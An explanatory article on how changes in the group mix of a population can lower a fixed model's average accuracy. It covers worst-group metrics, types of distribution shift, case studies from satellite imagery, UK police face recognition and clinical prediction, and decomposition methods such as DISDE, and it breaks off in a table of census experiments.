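# Subgroup Fairness and Changing Populations: Why Average Accuracy Can Mislead

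## What does average accuracy measure, and why can it fall when the model has not changed?

Subgroup fairness is the study of how well a machine learning model works for the different kinds of people or cases in the population it serves. The question arises because developers usually judge a model by its average accuracy over the whole population, which depends on the population's make-up. If that make-up changes, an unchanged model can score worse next year.

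In classification, the simplest setting, a model called a classifier takes a description of a case, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and picks one label from a fixed set. Developers check the classifier on a test set of cases with known labels that they kept out of training. Average accuracy is the fraction of those cases that it labels correctly. A group, or subgroup, is a part of the population that shares one or more attributes, such as region, age or language. Its group share is the fraction of cases that belong to it. Researchers often call these shares mixture weights.

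Researchers often define groups by combining an attribute with the label. A standard example is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers use to train hair-colour classifiers. *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides it into non-blond women (44% of the images), blond women (14%), non-blond men (41%) and blond men (1%). A classifier that got every blond man wrong would lose only about one point of average accuracy as a result. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports that a common image network trained on these photographs in the usual way had an average accuracy of 94.8%, but an accuracy of 41.1% on the group where it did worst.

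### The arithmetic of a changing mix

Suppose every case belongs to exactly one of K groups. Write s₁ to s_K for the group shares and a₁ to a_K for the model's accuracy on each group. Then

average accuracy = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + s_K a_K.

This is an identity because adding up the correct predictions in each group gives the same total as counting them all at once.

Now take the model to a population where the shares are t₁ to t_K, and suppose that its accuracy within each group stays the same. Subtracting one average from the other leaves

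change in average = (t₁ − s₁)a₁ + (t₂ − s₂)a₂ + … + (t_K − s_K)a_K.

If the model's accuracy on each group stays the same, the change in average accuracy is the sum, over all groups, of the change in each group's share times the model's accuracy on that group. The average falls whenever the model is, on balance, less accurate on the groups whose shares grow than on the groups whose shares shrink.

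Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, derive the same formula for risk, meaning average loss, which includes the error rate as one kind. They then write the change in risk as the product of three factors. The first is the size of the shift, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in group shares. This equals the fraction of the population that has in effect moved from one group to another. The second is the difference between the highest and lowest group risks. The third is an alignment factor between −1 and 1, which is positive when the population moves towards higher-risk groups. If all groups have equal risk, changing their shares does not change the average. If there are only two groups and their risks differ, the alignment factor is always 1 or −1, so the average rises or falls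 by the product of the first two factors.

With three or more groups, the drop in average accuracy depends on which groups people move between, as well as how many people move. For example, a model might be 96%, 90% and 60% accurate on three groups. If a tenth of the population moves from the first group to the second, the average falls by 0.6 points. If that tenth moves from the first to the third instead, the average falls by 3.6 points, the largest drop that a shift of this size can produce.

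### Two models that trade places

Model A is right on 96% of cases from a common group and 60% of cases from a rare one. When the rare group makes up 5% of cases, the model's average accuracy is 0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 60% = 94.2%. When the rare group makes up 30%, the average is 0.70 × 96% + 0.30 × 60% = 85.2%. The nine-point drop equals the change in the rare group's share, 0.25, times the 36-point accuracy gap between the groups. Nobody retrained Model A, and its accuracy within each group is the same as before.

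Model B is right on 92% of the common group and 85% of the rare one.

| Share of the rare group | Average accuracy, Model A | Average accuracy, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| 5% | 94.2% | 91.65% |
| 13.8% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| 30% | 85.2% | 89.9% |
| 50% | 78.0% | 88.5% |
| 100% | 60.0% | 85.0% |

If p is the rare group's share, Model A's average accuracy is 96 − 36p and Model B's is 92 − 7p. The averages are equal when 4 = 29p, at a share of about 13.8%, and Model B's is higher above that. A developer who compares the models on a test set with 5% rare cases will pick Model A, which does get more cases right for that population (94.2% against 91.65%). But each extra percentage point of share lowers Model A's average by 0.36 points and Model B's by only 0.07, and the developer can see this only by looking at the groups separately.

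Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. In the training data, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The four combinations of bird type and background are the dataset's groups. A model they trained in the ordinary way, by minimising average error on the training data, had 97.0% average accuracy and 63.7% accuracy on its worst group. A model they trained to minimise the loss on its worst group had 93.5% average accuracy and 91.4% accuracy on its worst group. The second model's average accuracy is 3.5 points lower, but on these measurements it would stay at or above 91.4% for any mixture of the four groups.

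Clinical microbiologists plot the same kind of crossover. *Comparison of three rapid diagnostic tests for bloodstream infections* compares the tests' sensitivity for Gram-positive and Gram-negative bacteria and charts which test performs best at each prevalence of Gram-positive infection. The chart's second axis is the relative importance of correctly identifying each type, so the best test depends on both the ward's mix of infections and a judgement about which type matters more to identify.

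### Worst-group and group-balanced accuracy

Two other summaries do not depend on each group's share of the test set. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group in a stated list, which is 60% for Model A and 85% for Model B. Group-balanced accuracy is the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, which is 78% for Model A and 88.5% for Model B. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets, calls group-balanced accuracy "adjusted accuracy" and uses "balanced accuracy" for the mean over labels rather than groups.

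Group-balanced accuracy is also an average over a particular mix, one in which every group has the same share (the 50% row in the table). Yang and colleagues found that it correlates positively with worst-group accuracy across models, and *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) reports the same result. But the two can be far apart for any one model. In a simulation with four groups, Kim and colleagues drew 90% of the training data from two groups, then tested on equal shares of all four. The mean group accuracy was about 66%, and the worst group's accuracy was about 31%.

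Worst-group accuracy, unlike the other two, is a floor on average accuracy when only the groups' shares of the population change. The average is weighted by those shares, which are non-negative and sum to one, so it always lies between the accuracy of the worst group and that of the best. It equals worst-group accuracy only when the worst group makes up the whole population. Sagawa and colleagues note that, in optimisation terms, the average loss is linear in the shares, so the worst possible mix is always a single group.

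The lowest group accuracy is a reliable floor for the average only if the groups are divided finely enough. Suppose Model A's rare group has two equal halves, with accuracies of 75% and 45%. Its group accuracy is 60%, but the average would fall to 45% in a population made up entirely of the second half. Splitting a group can never raise the minimum, because at least one part must have an accuracy no higher than the whole group's. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) makes the same observation about longer lists of groups, and adds that when there are many small groups, a single difficult one can lower the minimum.

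Worst-group accuracy can fall when the mix of examples within a group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) moderately altered the mix of bird species within a minority group of the Waterbirds dataset, but kept the label and background that define the group the same. Worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most of the existing methods it tested.

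### Subpopulation shift and its neighbours

Subpopulation shift is a difference in group shares between the population used to train and test a model (the source) and the population the model is used on (the target). Yang and colleagues write the source as a mixture of group distributions P_g with weights α_g, and the target as a mixture of the same P_g with different weights β_g. Because each P_g covers both the inputs and the labels of its group, a fixed model has the same accuracy within each group in both populations. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a health-risk model is trained on data from academic medical centres, where a minority group is 10% of patients, and then used in a region where that group is 30%.

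Other changes can lower the same average, and for them the arithmetic above fails or needs a different reading.

The relation between inputs and outcomes may change, so that the same record now points to a different result. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines this concept shift as a change in the distribution of labels given inputs, p(y | x), while the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same. In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) does not. Under concept shift, accuracy within each group can change, so the worst-group accuracy measured earlier no longer guarantees a minimum for any group.

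Subpopulation shift can look like concept shift. If the input does not identify a person's group, and the groups differ in how inputs relate to outcomes, then p(y | x) for the pooled population is a weighted average of p(y | x) in each group. Changing the groups' proportions can therefore change the pooled p(y | x) even when the relation within each group stays the same.

In label shift the outcomes become more or less frequent, while cases with a given outcome look as they did before. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) offers the example of prevention efforts that make an infection rarer but leave its clinical signs unchanged. For accuracy, this is the mixture identity again with the labels in the role of groups. In a yes-or-no task,

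accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence),

where prevalence is the share of positive cases, sensitivity the accuracy on positives and specificity the accuracy on negatives. Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, use synthetic data to show how badly this can mislead. Their chemical-toxicity style of model has lower sensitivity and lower specificity on an external test set than on an internal one, yet its accuracy goes up, because the two sets have different prevalences. Simple numbers show how. With a sensitivity of 70%, a specificity of 95% and a prevalence of 90%, accuracy is 72.5%. Lower both rates by two points and the prevalence to 60%, and accuracy rises to 78%. An unchanged model can look worse, then, and a worse one can look better.

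Group shares and label frequency often change together, since groups differ in how common an outcome is. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) separates the two changes by singling out a variable z alongside the label. The joint distribution of z and the label can change because the distribution of z changes, or because the label becomes more or less common at a given value of z. If z is the group and nothing else changes, the first is subpopulation shift. The second is a change within groups, and it can affect their accuracies.

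Finally, the target may contain groups that the source never had. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) call this domain generalisation in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets. In one of their examples, an animal-recognition model is applied to photographs from new wildlife cameras. The mixture identity still holds, but nobody has measured accuracy on the new group, and it may be below the floor set by the source groups. New groups are not always clearly distinct from changes in the proportions of existing ones. Koh and colleagues point out that a group may appear only rarely in training, and their satellite-image dataset combines the two problems, with familiar regions and unfamiliar years.

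Usage varies on this last point. Yang and colleagues count unseen attributes as one kind of subpopulation shift, and they note that BREEDS, a subpopulation shift benchmark, tests models on subclasses absent from training. The guaranteed floor does not apply in either case.

### Two senses of "upweighting"

The word "upweighting" causes confusion because it has two meanings. In one, a group's share of the population the model is used on rises, while the model's accuracy on that group stays the same. This happens to Model A as the group's share rises from 5% to 30%.

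In the other case, a developer gives a group more weight in training. For example, Sagawa and colleagues trained one set of models by sampling from every group with equal probability, however rare the group was in the data. This changes the model, and therefore its accuracy on each group, but not the population. Whether it helps the rare group has to be tested. Asiaee and Aryan use different symbols for the two quantities, λ for the weight a developer gives the minority group in training and π for the group's actual share. Setting λ to the group's share of the training data gives ordinary training, regardless of the target population's makeup.

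A developer can also give a group more weight in a metric without changing the model or the population. The bloodstream-infection comparison uses a factor r for relative importance, so that a group with share p counts as if its share were rp / (rp + 1 − p). In the two-model example, counting each rare case about 8.1 times at a true share of 5% gives Model A the same score, 85.2%, as a real share of 30% would. A factor of just over three is enough for Model B to score higher than Model A.

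Published averages can be weighted in ways that readers easily miss. The Waterbirds test set shows half of each kind of bird over water and half over land, so that the rare combinations have enough images for a reliable measurement. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, where 95% of waterbirds appear over water, and report the result as the average. Their 97.0% for ordinary training therefore estimates accuracy on a population like the training data. An unweighted average over the test images would give far more weight to waterbirds over land and landbirds over water.

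## Where has a changed population exposed a weakness that the average hid?

An analyst needs to know each group's share and the model's accuracy on each group, before and after the change, to attribute a fall in average accuracy to a changed population. Published cases rarely include all of these figures. The best-documented case comes from satellite images. Researchers studying police face recognition, medicine and chatbots have usually measured the gap between groups or the change in the population, but not both over time for the same system.

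### Satellite images of land use

FMoW-WILDS is the satellite-image dataset in the WILDS benchmark of Koh and colleagues. A model must assign each image to one of 62 categories of building or land use, such as a stadium, a dam or a shopping mall. Koh and colleagues trained an image network on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013. They tested it on places it had not seen, using 11,327 images from the same years and 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. Average accuracy was 59.7% on the earlier test images and 53.0% on the later ones.

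The groups are five world regions. *Discover and Cure* (2023), which uses the same dataset to test a training method, lists the number of images from each region. The following figures combine those counts with Koh and colleagues' regional accuracies.

| Region | Share of images, 2002–2013 | Share of images, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45.3% | 26.5% | 58.4% | 55.6% |
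| Americas | 27.3% | 36.3% | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 23.2% | 22.5% | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Oceania | 2.1% | 3.0% | 69.9% | 59.1% |
| Africa | 2.1% | 11.7% | 69.1% | 32.3% |

The model's accuracy fell within every region, so the more than fivefold rise in Africa's share of the images does not by itself explain the fall in the average. The model was least accurate on the later African images, although Africa was one of the two regions where it did best on the earlier images.

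The mixture formula can separate the two changes. The table below gives the average accuracy for each combination of regional mix and regional accuracies.

| | Accuracies of 2002–2013 | Accuracies of 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Regional mix of 2002–2013 | 59.8% | 55.2% |
| Regional mix of 2016–2018 | 61.2% | 53.0% |

Average accuracy fell by 6.8 points, from 59.8% to 53.0%. If only the regional mix had changed, the average would have risen by 1.4 points, because the model was initially more accurate on African and American images than on European ones. If the regional accuracies fall first and the mix changes afterwards, the change in mix lowers the average by 2.2 points. The changed mix therefore explains between none and about a third of the fall, depending on which change one counts first. Any method for attributing a fall to its causes has to resolve this ambiguity. In either order, most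 of the fall comes from lower accuracy within regions.

The earlier mix in this calculation comes from the training images, and may not exactly match the mix in the test images from the same years. Any difference is probably small, because the calculated average is within about 0.1 points of the one Koh and colleagues measured on those test images.

Accuracy on African images fell by 36.8 points, and Africa's share rose from 2.1% to 11.7%. The fall in accuracy took 4.3 points off the average, but would have taken off only 0.8 if Africa's share had not grown.

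In Koh and colleagues' validation sets, which developers use to tune a model before the final test, average accuracy was 61.2% on images from 2002 to 2013 and 59.5% on images from 2013 to 2016. That average hid a much larger drop in the weakest region, from 59.2% to 48.9%. If that region was Africa, as it was in the images from 2016 to 2018, it made up only 4% of the later validation set, which would explain why the average fell so little.

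Checking each region separately in 2013 would not have helped much either. Europe was the weakest region then, at 58.4%, and Africa looked safe at 69.1%. Accuracy within the regions later fell, so 58.4% was not a lower limit for later accuracy. The figure for Africa is a rough estimate, since about 230 of the earlier test images would be African if that set had the same mix as the training images. Sampling error could move the figure by several points, but it could not produce a fall of nearly 37 points.

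Koh and colleagues tested whether the model did so much worse on the later African images because those images were inherently harder. They trained another model on the same number of images, with half of them from 2013 to 2018. In the later test, its accuracy on the weakest region was 48.6%, compared with 32.3% for the first model, and its average accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 53.0%. They concluded that the first model did worse mainly because the images had changed in ways it had not learned, and less because they were inherently harder.

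A shortage of African training images does not fully explain the model's poor performance on Africa. Africa and Oceania each supplied about 1,600 images, yet in the later period the model did better on Oceania than on any other region. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which compares accuracy on familiar and shifted data, also reports that the models it tested generally did worst on Africa. Koh and colleagues suggest that buildings and land use in Oceania resemble those in regions with plenty of data, while those in Africa are more distinctive and may have changed faster. They also found that the African images contain far fewer recreational facilities and far more single residential units. This difference in labels may contribute, but if it existed in both periods, it cannot explain why the model did well on African images in the earlier one.

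Regions may also be too broad to use as groups. *OT on the Map* (2026), which measures how much image data differ between places, replaces the continents in this dataset with countries because conditions vary widely within a continent. Some of the apparent fall within Africa could therefore come from another change of mix, if the later images come from different African countries or from different kinds of places within them. The regional figures do not separate this from a change in how the same places look.

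FMoW-WILDS is good evidence that such failures happen, but it does not show how common they are. Koh and colleagues chose datasets for WILDS partly because the shift in each one substantially lowered performance. They left out other shifts they had examined that caused no appreciable drop, including changes of location in driving footage and changes of product category in Amazon reviews. The regional shares describe a collection of images, and Africa's growing share reflects how people gathered and divided the data. Researchers have since used the dataset to study model evaluation more generally. For example, *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) measures performance on the worst subpopulation of a given size.

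### Face analysis and police face recognition

The best-known demonstration of a hidden gap between groups came from changing the test set. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited three commercial programs that classify a person's sex from a photograph. They found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard face benchmark and 86.2% of another. They then assembled a more balanced set of 1,270 faces from photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. Error rates on this set were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

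As with the blond men in CelebA, even errors this frequent would barely lower average accuracy on a benchmark with few darker-skinned women. *Gender Shades* measured the gap between groups but did not track a program as its users changed. Mathematically, that gap implies a lower average in a population with more darker-skinned women.

The audit prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to begin assessing demographic differences in face recognition in late 2019, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Face recognition software must decide whether two images show the same person, which is a different task from classifying sex. NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 vendors that year and, as ID Tech Wire recounts, found that African American women were more likely than other groups to receive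 a false match when software searched a database of many faces. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that demographic differences persist in NIST's September 2026 results for comparing one face with another.

The most informative test on population mix comes from the UK. Police there use a face recognition algorithm from Cognitec to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the software returns the most similar photographs. Police forces and other agencies make about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test results.

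The Home Office commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. NPL reused the Metropolitan Police's 2022 set of photographs of 401 volunteers, who came from acting and extras agencies and from the police cadets (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). It searched for the volunteers in a database of about 180,000 custody images, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men. The volunteer's own photograph was in the database for some searches but not others.

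When the database contained the right photograph, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so there was almost no gap between groups. That success rate of over 99% did not reflect the gaps that appeared when the person was missing from the database. Any match is then false, and the software avoids one only if no photograph reaches a minimum similarity score, called the threshold. With the threshold at 0.8, it returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

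Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed all false matches in the test but opened a different gap between groups. The software found the right photograph in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for White volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers.

NPL also recalculated its results for different populations. It kept the software's measured behaviour for each group and changed only each group's share of the searches. This is the same calculation as for Model A and Model B, but with an error rate instead of accuracy. The table gives the results at a threshold of 0.7 for searches where the person is not in the database.

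| Mix of people searched for | Searches returning a false match | Black women's share of top false matches | White men's share of top false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 34% | 37% | 4% |
| National census | 15% | 15% | 16% |
| Police arrests | 13% | 9% | 29% |

The software returns false matches in 34% of these searches when the groups are equal in size, but in only 13% when the population resembles the people police arrest. The second rate is lower because White men make up 69% of those arrests and the software rarely returns a false match for them. A developer who tested the software on that population would measure the 13% rate. If the searches later shifted to equal groups, false matches would become about two and a half times as common without any change to the software.

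NPL concludes that the mix of people searched for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's own bias does. This is true of the overall pattern of false matches, which changes a great deal from row to row. But in the equal-groups row, which removes differences in the mix, Black women still account for 37% of top false matches and White men for 4%. In the arrests row, Black women are only 1% of the people arrested but account for 9% of top false matches.

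Those percentages describe people in the database whose photographs the software wrongly returns, and who may become suspects as a result. So two populations matter, the people police search for and the people whose photographs they hold. NPL notes that the make-up of the database can change the groups' false match rates. One likely reason is that a search for a Black woman has more chances of finding a lookalike in a database with more photographs of Black women. In that case each group's error rate would vary with the database even if the algorithm stayed the same, and reweighting the old rates would give the wrong answer.

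The mix of people police scan can also differ from both the census and the arrest figures. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) reports, from figures in the Guardian, that ethnic minority people made up 24% of the people South Wales Police selected for smartphone face scans in 2025, compared with about 7% of the area's population and 11% of arrests. The numbers are small (257 adults and 14 children), and the force uses different software, so NPL's error rates do not apply to it. Still, a test reweighted to match the local census would have given minority groups less than a third of their actual share of the people selected.

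The Home Office responded to the NPL results by buying a replacement algorithm, which it says police can use at settings with no significant variation between groups. Police forces had earlier argued successfully against a more accurate version of the system because it produced fewer potential suspects, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to flag ethnic minority people wrongly, and that some investigators did not know they had to treat a match as a lead and not as evidence (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026).

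A test may find no significant difference between groups only because it recorded too few errors to detect one. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports tests of software that compares passers-by with a watchlist. At a threshold used in some police deployments, there was no statistically significant difference between groups in false alerts. But even with a watchlist of 180,000 images, only three volunteers (an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man) had triggered a false alert, too few to establish a gap or rule one out. At a slightly lower threshold, false alerts were more common and the difference between groups was significant.

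Operational records have the same limitation. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live systems in 2024–25 were correct. That is reassuring about the overall error rate in that year's crowds, but ten mistakes are too few to show much about how the rate would change in a different crowd.

None of these tests followed one system while the people it scanned changed. They measured the gaps between groups, but the effect of a new population is a calculation that assumes each group's error rate stays the same.

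### A kidney-injury model moved between hospitals

In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, developed a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a potentially fatal condition, up to 48 hours ahead. It used records from the Veterans Health Administration (VA), the US health service for military veterans, and 94% of the patients in those records were men. *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined how the model would perform in a hospital with a more even balance of men and women.

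The University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* describes a partial rebuild of the model, using records of 278,813 VA hospital stays and 165,359 stays at the University of Michigan. The rebuilt model performed worse for women in both places. In the VA data, this would have had little effect on an average because few of the patients were women. If a model were ten points less accurate for women than for men, raising women's share of patients from 6% to 50% would lower its average accuracy by 4.4 points.

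That calculation assumes that the model works equally well for women in both health systems, but Cao and colleagues found that it did not. A difference in performance remained even after they matched female patients from the two systems on their characteristics, so differences between the patients were only part of the reason. According to the University of Michigan's account, the way clinicians treat men and women at the VA is a likely factor. Clinical practice can affect a model like this because the records contain the tests and treatments that clinicians chose, as well as the patient's condition.

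Cao and colleagues tried to repair the model by using Michigan data to add ten decision trees to the original 160. Each tree is a sequence of simple questions about the patient, and the model combines the trees' outputs. The added trees improved overall performance at Michigan and narrowed the gap between men and women there, but the gap widened when the extended model was applied to VA patients. A correction that works in one population can fail in another, as also happened with a welfare model that the city of Amsterdam piloted.

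In a broader study, *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion about the cause. They developed their own model for acute kidney injury and assessed it across six independent health systems. Its performance was likely to deteriorate from one site to another, and they traced this to differences between populations in the risk factors themselves. This is closer to concept shift than to a change in group shares.

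The mixture formula does not work for the area under the curve (AUC), which researchers often use to judge clinical models. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who does not. Some of those pairs consist of one man and one woman, so the overall AUC also depends on how men's scores compare with women's, and it is not a weighted average of the AUC for men and the AUC for women. A model could rank patients perfectly within each sex and still have a mediocre overall AUC because it gives all women scores that are too low. Researchers would have to recompute the AUC from individual scores to find out how much a new patient mix changed it.

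In this case, the group shares differed greatly between the two sites, and so did performance within at least one group. Cao and colleagues measured the gap between the sexes at each site. One can reasonably infer from this gap that a larger share of women would lower overall performance, but comparing the two sites cannot show this directly because too much else differs between them.

### Language models and their changing users

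Chatbots are the clearest recent example of a rapid change in who uses a model. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, tracks the consumer version of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Early users were disproportionately male, but that gap narrowed dramatically. Adoption also grew faster in lower-income countries. In May 2025, the growth rate in the lowest-income countries was more than four times the rate in the highest-income ones, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

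A small group of users can grow quickly and still barely change the chatbot's average accuracy. Suppose that low-income countries have 2% of users, and that their number grows by 40% while the number elsewhere grows by 10%. Their share rises only to about 2.5%. If the chatbot were 20 points less accurate for these users, its average accuracy would fall by about 0.1 points, even though 40% more people would receive the poorer service. Growth of this kind would have to continue for years before the average moved much.

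The mix of countries is also an imperfect guide to the mix of languages. A user in Nigeria or India may write in English, another language or a combination, and a model's accuracy may depend more on that choice than on where the user lives. When accuracy is measured by language, the relevant figure is the share of messages in each language or dialect.

People in different countries also ask for different things. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, which analyses conversations with a free and widely available chatbot, finds that schoolwork is the most common use in most countries and is especially common in poorer ones. Leisure use rises with a country's income. If more users come from low-income countries, the chatbot will receive more homework questions and a different mix of languages. A benchmark that translates the same exam questions into many languages would measure the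 accuracy gap between languages but miss the change in subject matter.

These three works study who uses chatbots and for what, but they do not measure how accurate the answers are for each group of users. No study appears to track both. The growth in lower-income countries is therefore evidence that each group's share of users is changing, but not that average accuracy has fallen as a result.

Measuring such an effect would be harder than it was for satellite images, where Koh and colleagues could test one fixed model on two sets of labelled pictures. Chatbot companies replace their models often, so accuracy may rise for every group while a growing share of requests comes from the groups the model serves least well. The average could then improve every year and still hide a persistent gap between groups. To separate the effect of new models from that of a changing population, a company would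 need to keep an old model and test it on samples of recent requests in each language, with fluent speakers judging the answers.

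## How can one tell whether the changed mix caused the fall?

For the satellite images, how much of the fall one attributes to changed group shares, and how much to lower accuracy within groups, depended on which change one counts first. Extending the two-model example shows why.

### Splitting the fall when the groups are known

Model A started with 96% accuracy on the common group and 60% on the rare group, which made up 5% of cases. Suppose the rare group's share rises to 30% while accuracy falls to 94% on the common group and 50% on the rare one. Average accuracy then falls by 13.4 points, from 94.2% to 80.8%.

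| | Old accuracies (96% and 60%) | New accuracies (94% and 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old shares (95% and 5%) | 94.2% | 91.8% |
| New shares (70% and 30%) | 85.2% | 80.8% |

If the shares change first, the average falls 9.0 points from the change in shares and then 4.4 from the lower accuracies. If the accuracies change first, it falls 2.4 points from the lower accuracies and then 11.0 from the change in shares. The amount attributed to each change differs by 2.0 points between the two orders because the rare group's accuracy fell eight points more than the common group's, and a quarter of the population moved into the rare group (0.25 × 8 = 2.0). Neither change alone would have caused those 2.0 points of the fall.

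In symbols, let s and t be a group's old and new shares, and a and b the model's old and new accuracies on it. Then

change in average = sum of (t − s)a + sum of s(b − a) + sum of (t − s)(b − a),

where each sum runs over all the groups. In the example the sums are −9.0, −2.4 and −2.0 points. An analyst can report the last of these, the interaction, as a separate item. Dividing it equally instead gives 10.0 points to the shares and 3.4 to the accuracies.

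Economists have long used a similar method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to split an income gap between two groups into a part due to their different characteristics, such as experience, and a part due to differences in how income depends on those characteristics. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) make this comparison in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*.

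Within-group accuracy is unreliable when it is measured on too few cases. In a test set of 2,000 with 5% rare cases, only 100 cases are rare. If a later set of 2,000 contains 600 rare cases, the measured fall in rare-group accuracy from 60% to 50% has a standard error of about 5.3 points, so it could be due to chance.

The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the population, as it did with the broad regions in the satellite data. Suppose again that Model A's rare group has two equal halves, with accuracies of 75% and 45%. If the harder half grows to five-sixths of the group, the group's accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, even though accuracy on each half is unchanged. In the calculation above, this would count as lower accuracy within the group, but the cause is a change in the group's own mix.

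*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) describes a procedure for lenders whose credit scores have become worse at separating borrowers who default from those who repay. The lender tests whether a changed mix of borrowers explains the decline, then whether a shift in their features does, and attributes the rest to real degradation of the model. This procedure has the same difficulty, because the unexplained part will include any change of mix that the lender's records do not show.

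### Comparing similar cases with DISDE

Listing groups by hand becomes impractical when a model predicts from dozens of features (recorded facts such as age or occupation). In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) developed DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), a method that compares cases by their features instead. It separates covariate shift (a changed mix of features) from concept shift (a changed relation between features and outcome).

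Some kinds of case may occur in only one of the two populations. If nobody in the source is over 70, there is no source accuracy for people over 70 to compare with the target. Cai and colleagues therefore make the comparison on a "shared distribution", an artificial population made up mostly of the kinds of case that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of features x in the source and the target, the frequency of x in the shared distribution is proportional to

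p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is small whenever either frequency is small.

Nobody can collect cases from this artificial population, so the analyst approximates it by reweighting real ones. The analyst trains a second classifier on the pooled cases to predict, from the features alone, whether a case came from the source or the target. Let π(x) be the probability it assigns to the target. If there are equal numbers of source and target cases, each source case receives a weight of π(x) and each target case a weight of 1 − π(x). A source case with a π of 0.02 is very unlike the target cases and receives almost no weight, while one that could equally have come from either population receives a weight of one half. A simple correction adjusts the weights when the two datasets differ in size.

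The analyst then calculates the original model's average accuracy on the source cases, the reweighted source cases, the reweighted target cases, and the unweighted target cases. The three differences between consecutive figures add up to the total fall in accuracy.

DISDE also works with a group label in place of the features, so Model A can illustrate it. The rare group makes up 5% of the source, 30% of the target and 9.6% of the shared distribution.

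| Step | What the step measures | Model A's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source to reweighted source | More cases that are familiar but hard | 94.20% to 92.54% |
| Reweighted source to reweighted target | A changed relation between features and outcome | 92.54% to 89.77% |
| Reweighted target to target | More cases that are unfamiliar | 89.77% to 80.80% |

The changed relation accounts for 2.8 points here, which lies between the 2.4 and 4.4 points from the two orders of counting. DISDE avoids choosing an order by measuring the change in accuracy on an intermediate mix. The choice of mix is a convention, and other shared distributions would give slightly different numbers, though Cai and colleagues found that their qualitative conclusions were not very sensitive to it. They also warn against reading much into the split of the mix's effect between familiar and unfamiliar cases. In this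 example, most of the effect counts as unfamiliar even though the source contained the rare group. The sum of the two parts, 10.6 points, is more meaningful than the split.

### The census experiments and their remedies

Cai and colleagues tried DISDE on US census data from 2018, with models that predict whether a person has a job. They created each shift themselves, so they knew the right answer in advance. The table gives the points of accuracy lost to each cause, and the accuracy on the target population before and after a remedy.

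| Training data and target | Familiar but hard | Changed relation | Unfamiliar | Remedy | Accuracy on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia without education data, used in Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education as a feature | 61% to 70% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under, used on everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the training data | 69% to 80% |
| Only people aged 25 or under, used on everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collect data from all ages | 66% to 73% |

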